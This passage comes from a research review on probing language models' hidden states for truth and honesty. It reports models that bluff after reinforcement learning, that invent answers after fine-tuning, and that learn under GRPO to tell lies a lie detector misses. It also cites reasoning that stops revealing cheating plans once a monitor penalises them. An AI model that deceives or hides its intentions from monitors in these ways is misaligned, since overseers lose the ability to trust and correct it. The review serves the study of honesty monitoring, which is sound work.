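| 0.95, checker | 85 | 98.3 | 95.0 | 0.999 |
| 3.00, checker | 100 | 99.6 | 99.2 | 1.000 |

In the ten collapsed runs of the main model, the frozen probe still ranked the puzzles well, with an AUROC between 0.92 and 0.99, but its accuracy at the original cut-off of zero fell to between 51% and 73%. Training had raised the scores of the underivable puzzles past this cut-off, to averages between 2 and 13, while the derivable ones averaged 22 to 27. The probe therefore classified 55% to 98% of underivable puzzles as derivable, in agreement with the model's false answers.

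This counts as hidden information by AUROC because the old direction still works. But an overseer who kept the old cut-off would have missed most of the bluffs. A new cut-off would fix most of this problem and should need far fewer labels than a new probe.

The reward may have helped to preserve the signal. A valid proof earned 1 and an unproved claim only 0.6, so the model could still gain from working out what follows from what. The code task has no such bonus, because answering "correct" earns the same reward for every program, but the probe results cover only Datalog. The runs were also short, at 100 to 160 steps, and longer training can stop a frozen probe from working, as it did in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*.

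It is also unclear whether the probe reveals more than the model's own probabilities do. Bottman and Oblomkov model the collapse as the same shift in the verdict's log-odds for all puzzles of a kind. If so, a collapsed model might still give "underivable" a higher probability on underivable puzzles than on derivable ones, even though it never gives that answer. An easy check would be to move the cut-off on the model's own scores, which worked for the small Qwen model that always answered yes.

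The results might not carry over to probes for deception in general. Bottman and Oblomkov cite *The Obfuscation Atlas*, which studied models that learned to cheat on coding tasks. A refitted probe for the task itself still separated cheating code from honest code, but refitted probes for deception in general did much worse.

### Rotation without loss

Reinforcement learning can substantially rotate the direction a probe finds, even when a refitted probe still separates the classes perfectly. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) compared a Qwen3-0.6B model with a public version trained with GRPO on school mathematics. Probes distinguished mathematics problems from factual questions with an AUROC of 1.00 in both versions. The probe directions from the two versions had an average cosine similarity of about 0.45, or an angle of about 63 degrees.

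This rotation is large compared with the 17 to 35 degrees that Tsatsos measured, but it is weak evidence about latent knowledge because the probes detected the type of question, not whether anything was true. A classifier that only counted words reached 0.99 on the same prompts, so the refitted probe was likely to succeed. Nabi did not train the second model, and other differences between the two models may have contributed to the angle.

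Jayabahu reports a clearer contrast between frozen and refitted probes. Reversing the rule in a task that compared two quantities lowered a frozen truth probe's AUROC to 0.000 in some layers, while a refitted probe scored 1.000 in those layers.

### Models that stop saying "I don't know"

Ordinary fine-tuning can damage honesty even when it doesn't reward bluffing. In *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a question-answering dataset, which made it much more likely to make up answers to unanswerable questions. Linear probes still separated answerable from unanswerable questions with high AUROC, whether they were trained on the fine-tuned model or kept frozen from the original. The result was the same when fine-tuning updated all the weights and when it updated only small added matrices.

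Shi and colleagues also report that honesty recovered sharply after only 60 updates on examples of when to decline. They take this as a sign that the model had kept its awareness of what it didn't know. However, much of the recovery on one benchmark, FalseQA, could be indiscriminate refusal. Training on these examples raised the F1 score for spotting unanswerable questions from 56.5 to 68.6, but if half the questions are unanswerable, a model that declined every question would score about 67. The difference between the refusal rates for unanswerable and answerable questions also shrank, from 23.3 to 20.9 percentage points.

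The researchers' own repair did better on questions about concepts that do not exist. It resets selected neurons to their values before fine-tuning and adjusts them to fit the rest of the network. The difference in refusal rates rose from 13.8 to 35.8 points, and accuracy on the fine-tuning task barely changed. But restoring old weights could also restore information that fine-tuning had removed, so the frozen probes are better evidence that the information was still in the model.

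### Knowing that a problem has no solution

A model may also invent a solution to a mathematics problem that has none. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells*, Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos (2026) trained two probes on the hidden states of seven models working on such problems. The knowledge probe predicts whether the problem is unsolvable, and the verbalization probe predicts whether the model's response treats it as unsolvable. The dataset has 313 solvable problems and 1,102 unsolvable variants, made by removing necessary information or adding a contradiction.

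The table shows the two probes' AUROC and what happened on unsolvable problems when the prompt included a strong hint that there might be no solution. The last two columns give the percentage of cases in which only one probe changed its prediction.

| Model | Knowledge, AUROC | Verbalization, AUROC | Only knowledge changed (%) | Only verbalization changed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.66 | 0.84 | 13.3 | 35.8 |
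| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 0.73 | 0.90 | 9.1 | 36.6 |
| Qwen3 4B Instruct | 0.79 | 0.83 | 8.6 | 29.5 |
| Qwen3 4B Thinking | 0.87 | 0.94 | 8.2 | 44.1 |
| Gemma 4 31B Instruct | 0.81 | 0.88 | 8.4 | 55.2 |

Responses stating that there was no solution also differed from invented solutions more on the verbalization probe than on the knowledge probe. Xiros and colleagues conclude that invented solutions mostly reflect a failure to output what the model represents, and that hints mostly change the output.

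The conclusion is plausible, but the way they trained the probes favors it. They combined hidden states from all the prompts. A problem keeps the same knowledge label under every prompt, so the knowledge probe learns to ignore the hints. The verbalization probe has to be sensitive to the hints because its label changes whenever the response does. It also reads tokens from the response it is classifying, which may be why its scores are higher.

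The models also differ in how well they know whether a problem is solvable. Llama's knowledge probe, with an AUROC of 0.66, often misclassifies problems, so some of Llama's invented solutions may be honest mistakes. For each model, the probe worked better on the reasoning version than on the ordinary one. This could be due to the reasoning version's training or to the extra reasoning it had done before the tokens used for the probe.

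### Rewarding answers that a lie detector misses

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested what happens when a developer uses a probe's score to decide the reward, which none of the training described so far did. They built a dataset of about 65,000 examples, each with background information, a question, a truthful answer and a deceptive one. They used labels for 5% of the examples to train a linear lie detector on a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then used the detector to help label the rest for preference tuning.

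The simulated labellers gave a truthful answer a reward of 1, a detected lie −1 and an undetected lie 2. Under the Bradley-Terry model, they would choose an undetected lie over the truth 73% of the time and a detected lie over the truth about 12% of the time. The paper gives 5% for detected lies, which doesn't match these rewards. The incentive to lie remains as long as some lies go undetected.

The result depended on the detector, the training algorithm and the penalty for moving away from the original model:

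| Training | Share of lies the detector caught | Deceptive answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| GRPO, weak penalty | about 68% | about 90% |
| GRPO, strong penalty | about 68% | close to 0% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With GRPO at the usual penalty, deception rose above 85% once the detector caught fewer than about three-quarters of the lies. With DPO, deception rose gradually and stayed below 25% at realistic detection rates. DPO learns from a fixed set of pairs, so it explores much less than GRPO. However, DPO was the stage that most increased false summaries in the open models, so it is not safe in general.

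If the detector catches a share t of lies at random, a lie earns 2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t on average, which exceeds the reward of 1 for the truth only when t is below one third. At t = 0.57 a lie would earn 0.29, yet the GRPO model lied 93% of the time. Exploration must therefore have led it to lies that went undetected far more often than those in the original dataset. Practice under the detector made trying to lie undetected more rewarding, just as practice under the checker made honest attempts more rewarding in Bottman and Oblomkov's runs.

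Optimising a model against a probe can make the probe unreliable, though not always. According to Bottman and Oblomkov, a later study by Fel and colleagues found that a probe from before training stayed largely reliable when its score was part of the reward, as long as no gradient passed through the probe. Cundy and Gleave recommend a detector that catches more than 90% of lies, a strong penalty for moving away from an honest original model, and separate monitoring that is not used in training.

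Cundy and Gleave's results do not show how training changed the models' internal representation of the truth, because the detector always read the original model's hidden states, even when scoring a trained model's answers. Many of the lies it missed from the model that lied 93% of the time still scored well above truthful answers. A lower cut-off would have caught them but raised more false alarms. A probe refitted on the trained model's own hidden states might do better still, but they do not report one.

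A monitor can also read a model's written reasoning. Cundy and Gleave cite an experiment by Baker and colleagues, who penalised reasoning that revealed a plan to cheat on a task. The model's reasoning then stopped triggering the monitor. This result concerns only the written text, so a plan that disappears from it could still be decodable from the model's hidden states with a probe.
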